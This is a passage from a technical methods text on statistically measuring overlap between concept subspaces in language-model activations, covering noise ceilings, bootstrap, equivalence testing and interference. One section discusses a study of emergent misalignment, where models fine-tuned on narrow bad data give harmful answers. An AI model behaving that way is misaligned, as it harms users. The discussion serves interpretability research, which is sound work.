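
When a concept has more than two levels, each direction has its own reliability. If the effect vectors have variance $\lambda_k$ along their $k$-th principal component, the reliability of that component is roughly $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + d/n)$. The two-level example has $\lambda = 1$ and $d/n = 4.1$, which again gives 0.20. A component with a tenth of that variance would have a reliability of 0.02. Weak components are therefore the most likely to look orthogonal to everything else.

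Some papers judge reliability from single prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the difference in activation for each pair of contrasting prompts, then averages the cosines between these differences and the steering vector, the direction a researcher adds to activations to change the model's output. This average measures how consistently the differences point the same way, but it is biased upward if each pair also contributes to the steering vector. With 500 pairs and no effect, the average cosine would be $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. With the effect in the example, it would be 0.050. Comparing each pair with a steering vector computed from the other pairs removes the bias.

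### Noise that raises the overlap

The attenuation formula predicts the average signed cosine. Overlap scores square the cosine, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The main contribution comes from $e^\top f$, the inner product of the two errors. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma_W$, both errors tend to lie in its high-variance directions, and their squared cosine is about $1/R$, where $R$ is the participation ratio of the noise. For two concepts with orthogonal effects outside those directions, the expected overlap is roughly

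$$\frac{(1 - r_A)(1 - r_B)}{R}$$

With isotropic noise, $R$ equals 4,096 and noise adds a negligible amount to the expected overlap score. If the same total noise is instead spread equally over 20 directions, the error energy is still 16.4 and the reliability is still 0.20, but two orthogonal concepts, whose true score is 0, have an expected score of about 0.03. Two concepts at 60 degrees, whose true score is 0.25, have an expected score of about 0.04. The difference between the two cases therefore shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.01.

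Noise inflates overlap more for concepts with many levels. If the effects of weekday and month were tiny compared with the noise in this example, their estimated subspaces would be random subspaces of 6 and 11 dimensions in a 20-dimensional space, with an expected overlap of $11/20$, or 0.55. An overlap score that falls as a researcher adds prompts is a sign of this upward bias, and one that rises is a sign of attenuation. A score that stays the same could still contain both errors, since they can cancel.

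### Why a balanced design keeps the errors apart

Researchers usually estimate both concepts from the same prompts, so the same noise enters both estimates. In a balanced set, its contributions to their inner product cancel on average. Let $s_i$ be +1 for past-tense prompts and −1 for present-tense ones, and let $t_i$ be +1 for plural and −1 for singular. If prompt $i$ has noise $\varepsilon_i$, the errors in the two estimated differences are

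$$e = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i s_i\,\varepsilon_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i t_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Noise in a "past plural" prompt pushes both estimates the same way, while noise in a "past singular" prompt pushes them in opposite ways. If the noise has the same covariance in every combination of tense and number, the covariance between the errors in the two estimates is proportional to $\sum_i s_i t_i$, which is zero when all four combinations are equally frequent. If the "past plural" prompts were much more varied than the rest, the errors would be positively correlated even in a balanced set.

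An unbalanced set loses the cancellation, and regression doesn't restore it. In the earlier example with a 3:1 imbalance, the labels for tense and number have a correlation of 0.5. A regression with both labels as predictors recovers the correct effects on average, but its errors have a correlation of −0.5, because any noise it wrongly credits to tense it tends to subtract from number. With 1,000 prompts, the error energy also rises from 16.4 to 21.8. If the true effects are orthogonal and each has a squared size of 4, the expected cosine is

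$$\frac{-0.5 \cdot 21.8}{4 + 21.8} \approx -0.42$$

The two orthogonal concepts would therefore appear to be 65 degrees apart. Subtracting averages without a regression gives an expected cosine of +0.57, partly because it also mixes the estimated effects. Adding prompts shrinks the regression error toward zero but does not remove the mixing.

### Split-half ceilings

A split-half ceiling is the overlap between two estimates of the same concept subspace, each made from a separate half of the data. It replaces 1 as the highest overlap to expect between two concepts that share a subspace. If tense and number have a cosine of 0.10 but two estimates of tense have a cosine of only 0.11, the 0.10 is low mostly because of noise.

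The halves have to be independent, so each template should go entirely into one half, as in a decoding test. Wording shared between the halves will raise the ceiling. Averaging over many splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

The sample sizes also have to match. Each half in the worked example has 500 prompts, so its reliability is 0.11 instead of 0.20. A ceiling from halves is therefore too low for a comparison between estimates from the full data. For signed cosines, the Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

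$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

The reliability with all 1,000 prompts is $2 \cdot 0.109/1.109 \approx 0.196$. It is simpler to estimate one concept from the first half of the prompts and the other from the second half, then compare the cosine between the two estimates with the uncorrected ceiling.

Neuroscientists apply the same idea to principal angles. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical coding of local and global positions in episodic memory*, recorded magnetic brain activity from 26 people as they watched sequences of nine video clips, arranged in three groups. They estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each position in the sequence. To estimate the angle that noise alone would produce, they split the trials for each position in half 30 times and measured the angle between the halves. The angles between position 1 and the later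 positions were significantly larger than this noise baseline, but the angle between positions 2 and 3 was not. Peng and colleagues interpret the lack of a significant difference as overlap between the codes for later positions. But the subspaces for those positions were less reproducible than the one for position 1, so the test had less power to detect a difference.

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a ceiling to compare two contrast directions. They asked four Llama and Qwen models to classify 768 patients' risk of diabetes as high or low from their records. The prompt also gave the relative cost of a missed case and a false alarm. One direction was the average change in activation when a missed case went from 2 to 20 times as costly as a false alarm. The other was the average change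 when a false alarm went from 2 to 20 times as costly as a missed case. The first change favours answering "high" and the second favours "low", so the two directions should be opposite if the model represents what the costs imply, and the same if it responds only to the larger number.

To estimate the ceiling, Liu and colleagues divided the training patients into halves and estimated the same contrast in each. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between the two directions stayed close to the ceiling for the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. The early layers therefore provided no evidence that the model distinguished the two kinds of cost change. Even in the later layers, the directions were far from opposite, and a classifier fitted to one contrast never reversed when applied to the other.

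Two features of this comparison can hide a real difference in the early layers. The ceiling uses half as many patients as the cosine it limits, so it is somewhat too low. The two contrast directions also come from the same patients, whereas the two halves used for the ceiling contain different patients. If some patients' activations respond unusually strongly to any large number, those patients raise the cosine between the contrasts but not the ceiling. Estimating one contrast from each half would avoid both problems. If the ceiling stays well above 0.8 in the later layers, the drop there is harder to dismiss, because both biases make a difference harder to detect.

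A low overlap is informative when the noise ceiling is high. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, a study of model outputs, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and measured the change in accuracy on each question. On one benchmark, the average correlation between the changes in different models was 0.00. Split-half correlations within each model were between 0.60 and 0.87, so noise could not have hidden a strong pattern common to all the models.

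### Correcting for attenuation

Dividing by the ceiling gives an estimate of the cosine without noise:

$$\cos(a, b) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat{a}, \hat{b})}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}$$

For the pair at 60 degrees with 1,000 prompts, $0.098/0.196$ recovers the true cosine of 0.5. The correction also multiplies the random error, raising the cosine's standard deviation from 0.015 to 0.08, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65 even if we know the reliabilities exactly. Uncertain reliabilities widen the interval further and can produce corrected values above 1. The formula doesn't apply directly to overlap scores, because we have to subtract the part that noise adds before dividing.

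*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* applies the correction to correlations between sets of cosines rather than to the directions themselves. The study estimated a separate truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, in 14 small models. Because directions in different models aren't comparable, it computed the 528 cosines between pairs of directions in each model and correlated these sets of cosines between models. To measure reliability, it ran the estimation four times per model with different samples of facts and averaged the six pairwise correlations between runs.

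For kinds of fact that the models knew, reliabilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. After the correction, agreement between models averaged 0.798 over all 91 pairs and ranged from 0.49 to 0.98. Models therefore tend to arrange the kinds of fact similarly, but the 0.798 is not a cosine between their truth directions.

Restricting the analysis to known facts raised OLMo-2-1B's reliability from 0.59 to 0.91. The first figure covers all 33 kinds of fact, and the second covers the 13 kinds on which the model's truth direction separated true from false statements reasonably well. The paper argues that a model has no truth direction for facts it doesn't know, so the rows for the other kinds consist mostly of noise. Excluding them is reasonable, but the result then covers fewer kinds of fact.

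The correction assumes that errors in the two measures are independent. Using the same sample of facts for two models breaks this assumption. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured the effect for one pair, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that their agreement was 0.035 higher with matched samples than with different ones. The study therefore uses different samples for its main result. Attenuation could be another shared error. If all the models perform poorly on the same kinds of fact, the cosines for those kinds will shrink towards zero in every model, which makes the arrangements look more alike. Removing the kinds on which the models perform worst probably limits this.

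In the study's early layers, near the input, agreement between models averaged only 0.03. But the estimates there were unreliable. Repeated estimates from a single model agreed hardly better, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.12, so we can't conclude from the low agreement that the models arrange facts differently in early layers. The result does support the paper's narrower point that the agreement in later layers was not already present near the input.

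A ceiling computed from split halves does not account for the effect of choices that are the same in both halves. In the same study, omitting the full stop at the end of each sentence rotated a model's overall truth direction by more than 60 degrees (cosine 0.47). Repeating the estimation with new facts but the same punctuation would not reveal this sensitivity, so a researcher has to vary the format as well as the sample to measure it.

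### Cross-validated inner products

Another approach removes the error terms before any division. Let $\hat{a}_1$ and $\hat{a}_2$ be estimates of tense from separate halves, and $\hat{b}_1$ and $\hat{b}_2$ the same for number. The errors in different halves are independent, so $\hat{a}_1^\top\hat{a}_2$ averages $\|a\|^2$ and $\hat{a}_1^\top\hat{b}_2$ averages $a^\top b$. This leads to the estimate

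$$\cos(a, b) \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{a}_1^\top\hat{b}_2 + \hat{a}_2^\top\hat{b}_1\right)}{\sqrt{\left(\hat{a}_1^\top\hat{a}_2\right)\left(\hat{b}_1^\top\hat{b}_2\right)}}$$

This formula is closely related to the attenuation correction, but its numerator never multiplies errors from the same prompts. It therefore also works for the unbalanced regression, whose correlated errors produced a cosine of −0.42 between orthogonal concepts. However, if a concept has little effect, the product of its two estimates in the denominator can be negative, and the formula then gives no usable result.

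In a balanced design, the product $(\hat{a}_1^\top\hat{b}_1)(\hat{a}_2^\top\hat{b}_2)$ estimates squared overlap without the upward bias from anisotropic noise. Its two factors are independent and each has expected value $a^\top b$, so the product has expected value $(a^\top b)^2$. Averaging ordinary squared cosines over more splits would not remove the bias.

The estimate can still be imprecise after the bias is removed. For the concepts at 60 degrees, with 1,000 prompts and known effect sizes, a single split estimates the true squared cosine of 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.10 if the noise is isotropic. If all the noise lies in 20 directions, the standard deviation is about 3.6, although a squared cosine can't exceed 1. Averaging over splits helps, but data with such concentrated noise contain too little information to distinguish 60 degrees from 90.

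Using separate halves also protects against selection bias. A researcher who computes the overlap at every layer and reports the lowest value will tend to pick a layer where noise happened to reduce it. Choosing the layer on one half and measuring the overlap on the other avoids this. Zhang and colleagues similarly used separate sets of answers to identify the tenth of questions on which irrelevant text hurt a model most and to measure the average loss on those questions. For GPT-5.5 on one benchmark, that loss was 12.0 percentage points, compared with 20.6 when the same answers were used for both steps.

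### The bootstrap

A bootstrap repeats the analysis on prompts drawn with replacement from the original set. Prompts should be drawn separately within each combination of levels to preserve the balance, and those that share a template should be drawn together.

The spread of the bootstrap results shows how much the measured overlap varies, but the usual confidence interval can be badly misplaced. The original estimates already contain sampling error, and resampling adds the same amount again. In the example with 1,000 prompts, this raises the squared length of each estimate from about 20.4 to 36.8, while the average inner product stays the same. The measured cosine is 0.098, but the bootstrap cosines average 0.054, and 95% of them lie between about 0.03 and 0.08. That interval excludes both the measured value and the true cosine of 0.5.

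Combining a bootstrap with a split-half ceiling can cause the opposite error, a ceiling that is too high. If the researcher resamples before splitting, copies of one prompt can end up in both halves, so the halves share noise. Splitting first and resampling within each half prevents this.

The bootstrap is better suited to estimating how much overlap noise creates. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate a noise floor for their measure of how unstable a model's answers are when irrelevant text is added. The measure averages absolute changes, so sampling noise makes it positive even if the text has no effect. They drew both conditions from the answers without added text and recomputed the measure. For gpt-oss-120b on one benchmark, the measured instability was 6.6 percentage points and the noise floor was 5.3, so most of the apparent effect was sampling noise.

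For concept subspaces, the label permutation used with decoders serves the same purpose, giving the overlap that noise would produce if one of the two concepts had no main effect. Subtracting this noise floor corrects the measured score only approximately, because noise makes up a smaller share of estimates with a real effect than of estimates from shuffled labels. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that their adjustment corrects for the noise floor but is not an unbiased estimate of the effect.

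### Regularisation and worst-case bounds

Regularisation reduces noise by restricting the estimates, but its most common form, a ridge penalty on the regression coefficients, doesn't change the principal angles in a balanced design. The penalty shrinks every effect vector of a concept by the same factor, which leaves the vectors' directions unchanged.

Restricting the estimates to fewer directions can help more. Suppose both true effects lie within 400 directions that the researcher identified from other text. Projecting the activations onto these directions lowers the error energy from 16.4 to 1.6 and raises the reliability from 0.20 to 0.71. But if the effects lie partly outside the chosen directions, the projection changes the angle between them. Projecting onto high-variance principal components is risky because it can remove much of a concept that lies mostly outside them, and it pushes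 the estimates of different concepts towards the same part of the space. The researcher also has to apply the same projection when computing any null or ceiling.

Perturbation bounds of the Davis–Kahan type take a different approach. They limit how far an estimated subspace can be from the true one, given the size of the error. For a single direction, the bound is

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|e\|}{\|a\|}$$

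With 1,000 prompts, the right-hand side is about $4.05/2$, or 2.0, so the bound allows any angle. The bound becomes informative only when the error energy is less than the energy of the effect, which in this example requires more than 4,096 prompts. With 20,000 prompts, it limits the error to about 27 degrees, close to the typical error of 24 degrees.

For a pair of concepts, the worst-case bound is much more pessimistic than the typical case. If two estimated directions are at right angles and each may be off by 27 degrees, the true angle could be as small as 36 degrees. But this would require each true direction to be tilted from its estimate straight towards the other, which is very unlikely with independent errors in thousands of dimensions. Under isotropic noise, the attenuation correction puts the true angle within about 1.2 degrees of 90. The worst-case bound still holds when the errors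 are correlated, because it makes no assumption about their direction. For a concept with several levels, however, the bound divides the error by the size of the weakest effect the researcher keeps, so a single weak direction can make it useless for the whole subspace.

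## Setting a threshold for separation

After correcting for noise, a researcher still has to decide whether the overlap between two concepts is low enough to call them separate. A fixed angle can't serve as the threshold. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an angle of 76 degrees between two effect vectors is more than 15 standard deviations from a right angle under the isotropic null, but it is typical of unrelated concepts if the participation ratio is 20. Noise can also make a true angle of 60 degrees measure as 76, as in the earlier example with 4,000 prompts.

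A fixed overlap score is also hard to interpret as a threshold. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) computed the score between ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment, political leaning and depression in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They call 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning near-orthogonal and count 0.34 between sentiment and depression as low. Uniformly random subspaces of that size would score between 0.003 and 0.005 in these models, so 0.19 is roughly 40 to 70 times higher than chance. But part of the 0.19 may be an artefact of the mean activation. The paper's formula doesn't subtract the mean, so it is probably among the ten directions for every concept, and one shared direction out of ten adds 0.1 to the score. Without a matched baseline, we can't tell whether 0.19 is high or low.

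### Between a floor and a ceiling

A normalised score places the observed overlap between a floor, the average under the covariance-matched null, and the split-half ceiling:

$$S = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0 means the two concepts overlap as much as unrelated ones, and a score of 1 means they overlap as much as two estimates of one concept. The score is negative if the overlap is below chance, as it was for the preparatory and movement subspaces that Elsayed and colleagues studied. If the two concepts have different ceilings, the geometric mean of the ceilings is a reasonable choice, because noise in either estimate lowers the overlap.

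Suppose two concepts have an observed overlap of 0.06, the isotropic null is 0.001 and the covariance-matched floor is 0.05. The overlap is 60 times the isotropic value but only 1.2 times the floor. With a ceiling of 0.55, the score is $0.01/0.50 = 0.02$, so the concepts look about as separate as unrelated ones. With a ceiling of 0.08, the score is $0.01/0.03 = 0.33$, but even two estimates of the same concept would overlap by only 0.08, so we can't tell from the data whether the concepts are separate or identical.

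Like the overlap score itself, the normalised score isn't the share of directions that two concepts have in common.

### Uncertainty in each term

All three terms are estimates. Suppose the standard errors are 0.01 for the observed overlap, 0.01 for the ceiling and 0.002 for the floor, with independent errors. Fieller's method, a standard way to compute confidence intervals for ratios, then gives:

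| Ceiling | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.39 to 1.53 |

The second interval runs from below chance to above the ceiling. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for its denominator does not include zero. That rule excludes the worst cases, but this example would pass because its denominator's interval is 0.01 to 0.05, so the interval for the score itself is still needed.

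Random sampling adds little uncertainty to the floor, because researchers can draw as many subspaces as they want. The choice of covariance matters more. If removing a dominant direction lowered the floor from 0.05 to 0.03 without changing the other terms, the score would rise from 0.02 to 0.06 with the high ceiling and from 0.33 to 0.60 with the low one.

Using more random splits makes the ceiling more precise only up to a point. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which builds a reference subspace from repeated brain recordings, shows that the error from using a limited number of random splits is proportional to one over the square root of that number. This error is relative to the average over all possible splits of the same data, so more splits can't remove the error that comes from having too few prompts.

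The estimated ceiling can also be too low. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed common estimators of the best score any model could reach in predicting noisy brain recordings, and found that they underestimate it in different settings. One estimator treats all variation between repeated trials as noise, so it sets the ceiling too low if the brain's response really changes from trial to trial. The same could happen with a concept whose effect really differs between prompt templates. As long as the observed overlap is above the floor, a ceiling that is too low raises the score and makes the concepts look less separate.

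A ceiling that is too high is more dangerous because it makes concepts look separate. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes how the ceiling can be inflated when researchers correlate each participant's data with a group average that includes that participant. Noise alone then gives a value of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.128 for the study's 61 people, as it does when steering vectors are compared with their own prompt pairs. For concept subspaces, the equivalent mistake is comparing an estimate from half the prompts with one from all of them. The full set contains two halves, so $n$ is 2, and the cosine would be about 0.71 and the overlap 0.5 even if the concept had no effect.

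### Failing to beat chance

In the example, the observed overlap exceeds the floor by 0.01, about one standard error, so it isn't significantly above chance. A small enough prompt set will give a non-significant result for almost any pair of concepts, so this result doesn't show that the two are separate. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. Such results are often inconclusive. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined replications of studies that had reported no effect, and in 11 of them found no convincing evidence either for an effect or for its absence.

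What a significant result shows also depends on the reference value. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) recorded from the motor cortex of four people who moved a cursor through a brain implant. They compared activity while the cursor was approaching its target with activity while it was moving away. In three of the four people, the alignment index was significantly lower than for shuffled data. The paper calls the shuffled value a chance level, but it is a ceiling in the terms used here, because shuffling the two kinds of activity together estimates how well they would align if they didn't differ at all. An overlap below the ceiling shows that two subspaces are not identical, which is a much weaker claim than that they are separate.

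*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* instead uses the overlap expected by chance as a floor. It applies the covariance-matched test of Elsayed and colleagues to the neural activity for two agents in a task, the player and the prey. An alignment index significantly below this floor is strong evidence of separation, but many concepts that are separate enough for practical purposes would fail the test because their overlap is close to chance.

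### Testing for a negligible overlap

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter. The researcher first fixes the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual version tests the effect separately against a lower and an upper bound. A claim of separation needs only the upper bound, because overlap below chance doesn't count against it. Lakens also describes this one-sided form.

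The researcher claims separation only if the upper confidence limit for the excess over the floor is below the tolerance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that a test at the 5% level corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval. In the example, the interval's upper end is $0.01 + 1.645 \cdot 0.0102$, or about 0.027, so the researcher can claim separation if the tolerance is 0.03.

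But they pass with either ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.08, a tolerance of 0.03 covers the whole distance from the floor to the ceiling, so two estimates of the same concept could pass as well. It's safer to set the tolerance as a share $\tau$ of that distance. The researcher can't simply multiply $\tau$ by the measured distance and treat the product as a fixed number, because the distance has sampling error of its own. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) makes this point about standardised effect sizes in general. Rearranging the inequality $S < \tau$ avoids the problem:

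$$\text{observed} - (1 - \tau)\cdot\text{floor} - \tau\cdot\text{ceiling} < 0$$

The concepts pass if the upper confidence limit of the left-hand side is below zero. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a ceiling of 0.55, the left-hand side is −0.040 and its upper limit is −0.023, so they pass. With a ceiling of 0.08, the left-hand side is +0.007 and they fail. The rearrangement is valid only if the ceiling is above the floor, which needs a separate check.

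An overlap can be significantly above chance and still negligible. With enough prompts, a researcher could measure an excess of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001. The concepts would overlap slightly more than unrelated ones, but would still pass the test at $\tau = 0.1$ with a ceiling of 0.55.

The standard error has to be based on the number of independent prompts. Nadaf tested whether an edit to a fine-tuned model reduced its harmful answers more than its ability to portray a harmful author. The confidence interval for the standardised difference, −0.33 to 0.14, lay inside a tolerance of ±0.4 fixed in advance. But the 195 test items came from 75 distinct prompts. When each prompt was treated as a single unit, the interval extended beyond the tolerance, and Nadaf withdrew the claim of equivalence. The same problem arises in measuring concept subspaces when prompts share a template.

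### Where a tolerance could come from

The best tolerance is based on the consequences of a difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line. They report feeling slightly better rather than the same when the difference reaches 9 millimetres, so smaller differences don't matter much to them.

A similar argument applies to concept erasure. A researcher who can accept losing 2% of another concept's effect energy has a tolerance of 0.02 for projection leakage. This tolerance applies to the leakage itself, not to its excess over the floor, because if unrelated concepts leak by 0.05, erasing one removes 5% of the other even when chance explains the loss. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use their raw score of 0.19 in this way to argue that suppressing sentiment preserves at least 80% of the structure for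 political leaning.

For claims about how a model organises its concepts, there is usually no such harm to calculate. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better criterion can use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. With the standard errors in the example, truly unrelated concepts have an 80% chance of passing the test if the tolerated excess is about 0.025. That number reflects the experiment's precision, so it doesn't show that an overlap of 0.025 is harmless.

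Whatever the tolerance's source, the researcher should fix it before seeing the overlaps, because otherwise it's easy to choose one just above the result. A researcher who can't justify a value in advance can report the upper confidence limit on the overlap and let readers apply their own tolerance. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for tolerances chosen after seeing the data and plots the smallest tolerance the data support at each error rate.

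### Thousands of comparisons

Twenty concepts form 190 pairs, and measuring each pair in 32 layers makes 6,080 comparisons. If every pair were unrelated, about 304 comparisons would appear to show more overlap than chance at the 5% level. If every pair instead overlapped by exactly the tolerated amount, an equivalence test at the same level would wrongly classify about 304 comparisons as separate.

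The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one such error. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6,080, the next with 0.05/6,079 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first cut-off is about 0.000008, which random sampling may be unable to reach. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends adding 1 to both the count of extreme random results and the number of draws, so that a p-value can never be zero. With 10,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.0001, which is too large for any of the 6,080 comparisons to pass. At least 121,599 draws would be needed.

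Holm's procedure can also be too strict, because overlaps in neighbouring layers are usually similar. Neuroimaging researchers, who test many thousands of brain locations at once, often use the distribution of the maximum instead. For each random draw, they recompute the statistic at every location and keep the largest value. An observed value is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method accounts for the dependence between tests, but only if each draw preserves it, for example by shuffling the prompt labels once and using the same shuffle in every layer. It can take a lot of computation. *Accelerating Permutation Testing in Voxel-wise Analysis through Subspace Tracking* (2017) recovered an accurate distribution of maxima from as little as 0.35% of the values, though 0.1% was too few.

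Pairs that share a concept are also dependent. For example, an unusual estimate for tense affects all 19 of its pairs. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) tested whether overlap between the brain-scan subspaces of 16 sites predicted how well a classifier transferred between them. To account for the dependence between pairs that share a site, it shuffled the site labels jointly across the rows and columns of the overlap matrix, which kept each site's values together. The same method could test whether grammatical concepts overlap more with one another than with other concepts.

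Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A researcher who lists the pairs that passed has to correct for every pair tested. But the claim that all 190 pairs are separate at one prespecified layer needs no correction if every pair passes at the 5% level. If that claim is false, at least one pair isn't separate, and that pair had at most a 5% chance of passing.

### Control concepts and the persona subspace

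Even a covariance-matched floor may not account for overlap that the extraction procedure creates. Two subspaces may overlap because they come from the same templates or because the researcher pooled the same layers. Researchers can detect this overlap by running matched control concepts through the same procedure, with the same number of levels, prompts and retained directions as the concepts of interest.

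Nadaf's study shows how much they can change the interpretation. Models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf searched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, for a representation of a reckless speaker that exists before such fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing its writer as reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious. The differences in activation, pooled over 24 layers, gave a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code.

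The average overlap between domains was 0.513, about 657 times the isotropic value of 0.00078. On its own, this looks like overwhelming evidence for a special persona representation. But Nadaf built control subspaces in the same way for writing style and topic:

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Multiple of the isotropic value |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.801 | 1,025 |
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 |
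| Topic | 0.455 | 582 |

Persona subspaces were significantly more alike across domains than topic subspaces ($p = 0.0017$), but the difference was only 0.058, and style subspaces were even more alike than persona subspaces. The factor of 657 is mostly evidence that uniformly random directions are a poor baseline for contrasts built this way.

Controls also need to be matched to the concept being tested. An earlier version of the experiment used a single formal-versus-casual contrast for style in every domain, which made the style subspaces nearly identical. Nadaf replaced it with 12 varied contrasts, the same number as for persona. Style still scored highest, and Nadaf argues that the comparison remains unfair because formal language looks much the same in medicine and in code. That is a good reason not to conclude that persona is a kind of style, but it doesn't make the isotropic value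 a better baseline.

These overlaps tested whether the persona subspace is the same across domains, but a claim of separation concerns two different concepts. The same lesson applies because both claims depend on the overlap that the procedure would give for ordinary concepts. An overlap of 0.06 between tense and number would look low if control concepts typically overlapped by 0.20, but unremarkable if they typically overlapped by 0.05. The isotropic value would be about 0.001 in both cases.

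Nadaf also tested separation directly by combining the domains into an eight-dimensional core for each contrast. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097. Both overlaps are below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance, although the paper doesn't base that limit on any consequence of overlap. They are also about 117 and 62 times the isotropic value, so Nadaf describes persona as distinct from style but not orthogonal to it.

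A rough normalised score for persona and style can use persona's own overlap between domains, 0.513, as the ceiling. The score is 0.35 with the isotropic floor and 0.20 with the overlap between persona and topic as the floor. Both scores are approximate because the ceiling comes from four-dimensional subspaces and the other values from eight-dimensional ones, but the choice of floor clearly matters.

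Processing steps can also raise the baseline similarity. In another comparison, Nadaf measured how similarly three kinds of harmful fine-tuning shifted the model's activations, after removing a direction common to all three. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.014 expected for random directions. Random fine-tuning updates put through the same steps gave 0.11, partly because removing a common direction leaves correlated remainders. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle to probes. For each concept, they train a second probe on a control task with the same inputs and use it to isolate the concept-specific part of their alignment measure.

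It also helps to test the complete decision rule on cases with a known answer. The rule should never classify two halves of the data for one concept as separate, and it should classify a concept with shuffled labels as undecided. A simple rule such as "overlap below 0.1" would usually classify the shuffled concept as separate from every other concept.

Rejecting null cases is only a minimum requirement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in Pythia models, labelling each with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. The labelling test rejected all 16 artificial null features. The researchers then removed features that had passed, one at a time, to see whether the model became worse at predicting the labelled token in particular. This happened for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The labels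 were therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted features lacked the specific effect expected from their labels.

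## Whether overlap predicts interference inside the model

Overlap scores and decoding accuracies describe the activations at one layer. Interference occurs when changing one concept alters the model's behaviour on another. It also depends on every later layer, so only experiments can show how well overlap predicts it. Few studies have tested this so far, and they report a weak relationship that varies between models.

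### Why geometry and interference can part ways

Let $m_B(x)$ be a measure of behaviour on B, such as the log-odds of a plural verb against a singular one, as a function of the activation $x$. Its gradient $g_B$ is the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises $m_B$ fastest. Removing A's subspace subtracts $P_A x$, so to a first approximation

$$\Delta m_B \approx -\,g_B^\top P_A\, x$$

In this formula, the effect depends on how much of the activation lies in A and on the gradient, which is a decoding direction set by the later layers. B's subspace does not appear in the formula.

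In the worked pair, suppose an activation has 2 units along $e_1$ from concept A and 2 units along B's tilted direction, so $x = (3, 0, 1.73, 0)$. If later layers measure B by projecting onto the tilted direction, they get 3, and removing A lowers this to 1.5. If they instead divide the third entry by 0.866, they get 2 before and after A is removed. The overlap score is 0.125 in both cases. Even if B's direction were $e_3$, at right angles to A, removing A would change the measurement of B if later layers added the first and third entries together.

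The overlap score is also the same in both directions, but interference need not be. The effect of removing B on behaviour A depends on $g_A$ and $P_B x$, and it may be much larger or smaller than the effect of removing A on behaviour B.

Large interventions have effects that the formula leaves out. Activations are rescaled before each layer, so removing a subspace that holds 20% of an activation's squared length makes everything else 12% larger. Nonlinearities can mix orthogonal components more strongly. Suppose a neuron takes one input from A and one from B, each 0 or 1, and outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. It is active only when both inputs are 1, so setting $a$ to 0 also removes the effect of B.

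Redundancy can hide interference. When a researcher removes information from the last token, earlier tokens usually still hold it, and attention heads in later layers can copy it back. The model's behaviour then stays the same even if it normally relies on the removed subspace.

### How to test for interference

The direct test is to intervene on A and measure behaviour on both A and B. If the intervention leaves A intact, it can't show whether A can be changed without disturbing B. The useful measure is therefore the effect on B relative to the effect on A.

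The control is an intervention on random subspaces of the same dimension as the learned ones, but it should also shift the activations by the same distance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random plane holds about 0.05% of an activation's squared length, so removing it moves the activation by about 2% of its length. Removing a learned plane that holds 10% of the squared length moves it by 32%. Almost any shift that large could change the output more than the 2% shift does.

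The values the researcher sets the scores to matter too. Projecting out a subspace sets the scores to zero, which also removes any part of the average activation that lies in the subspace. Setting them to their average over the prompts instead removes only the variation between prompts.

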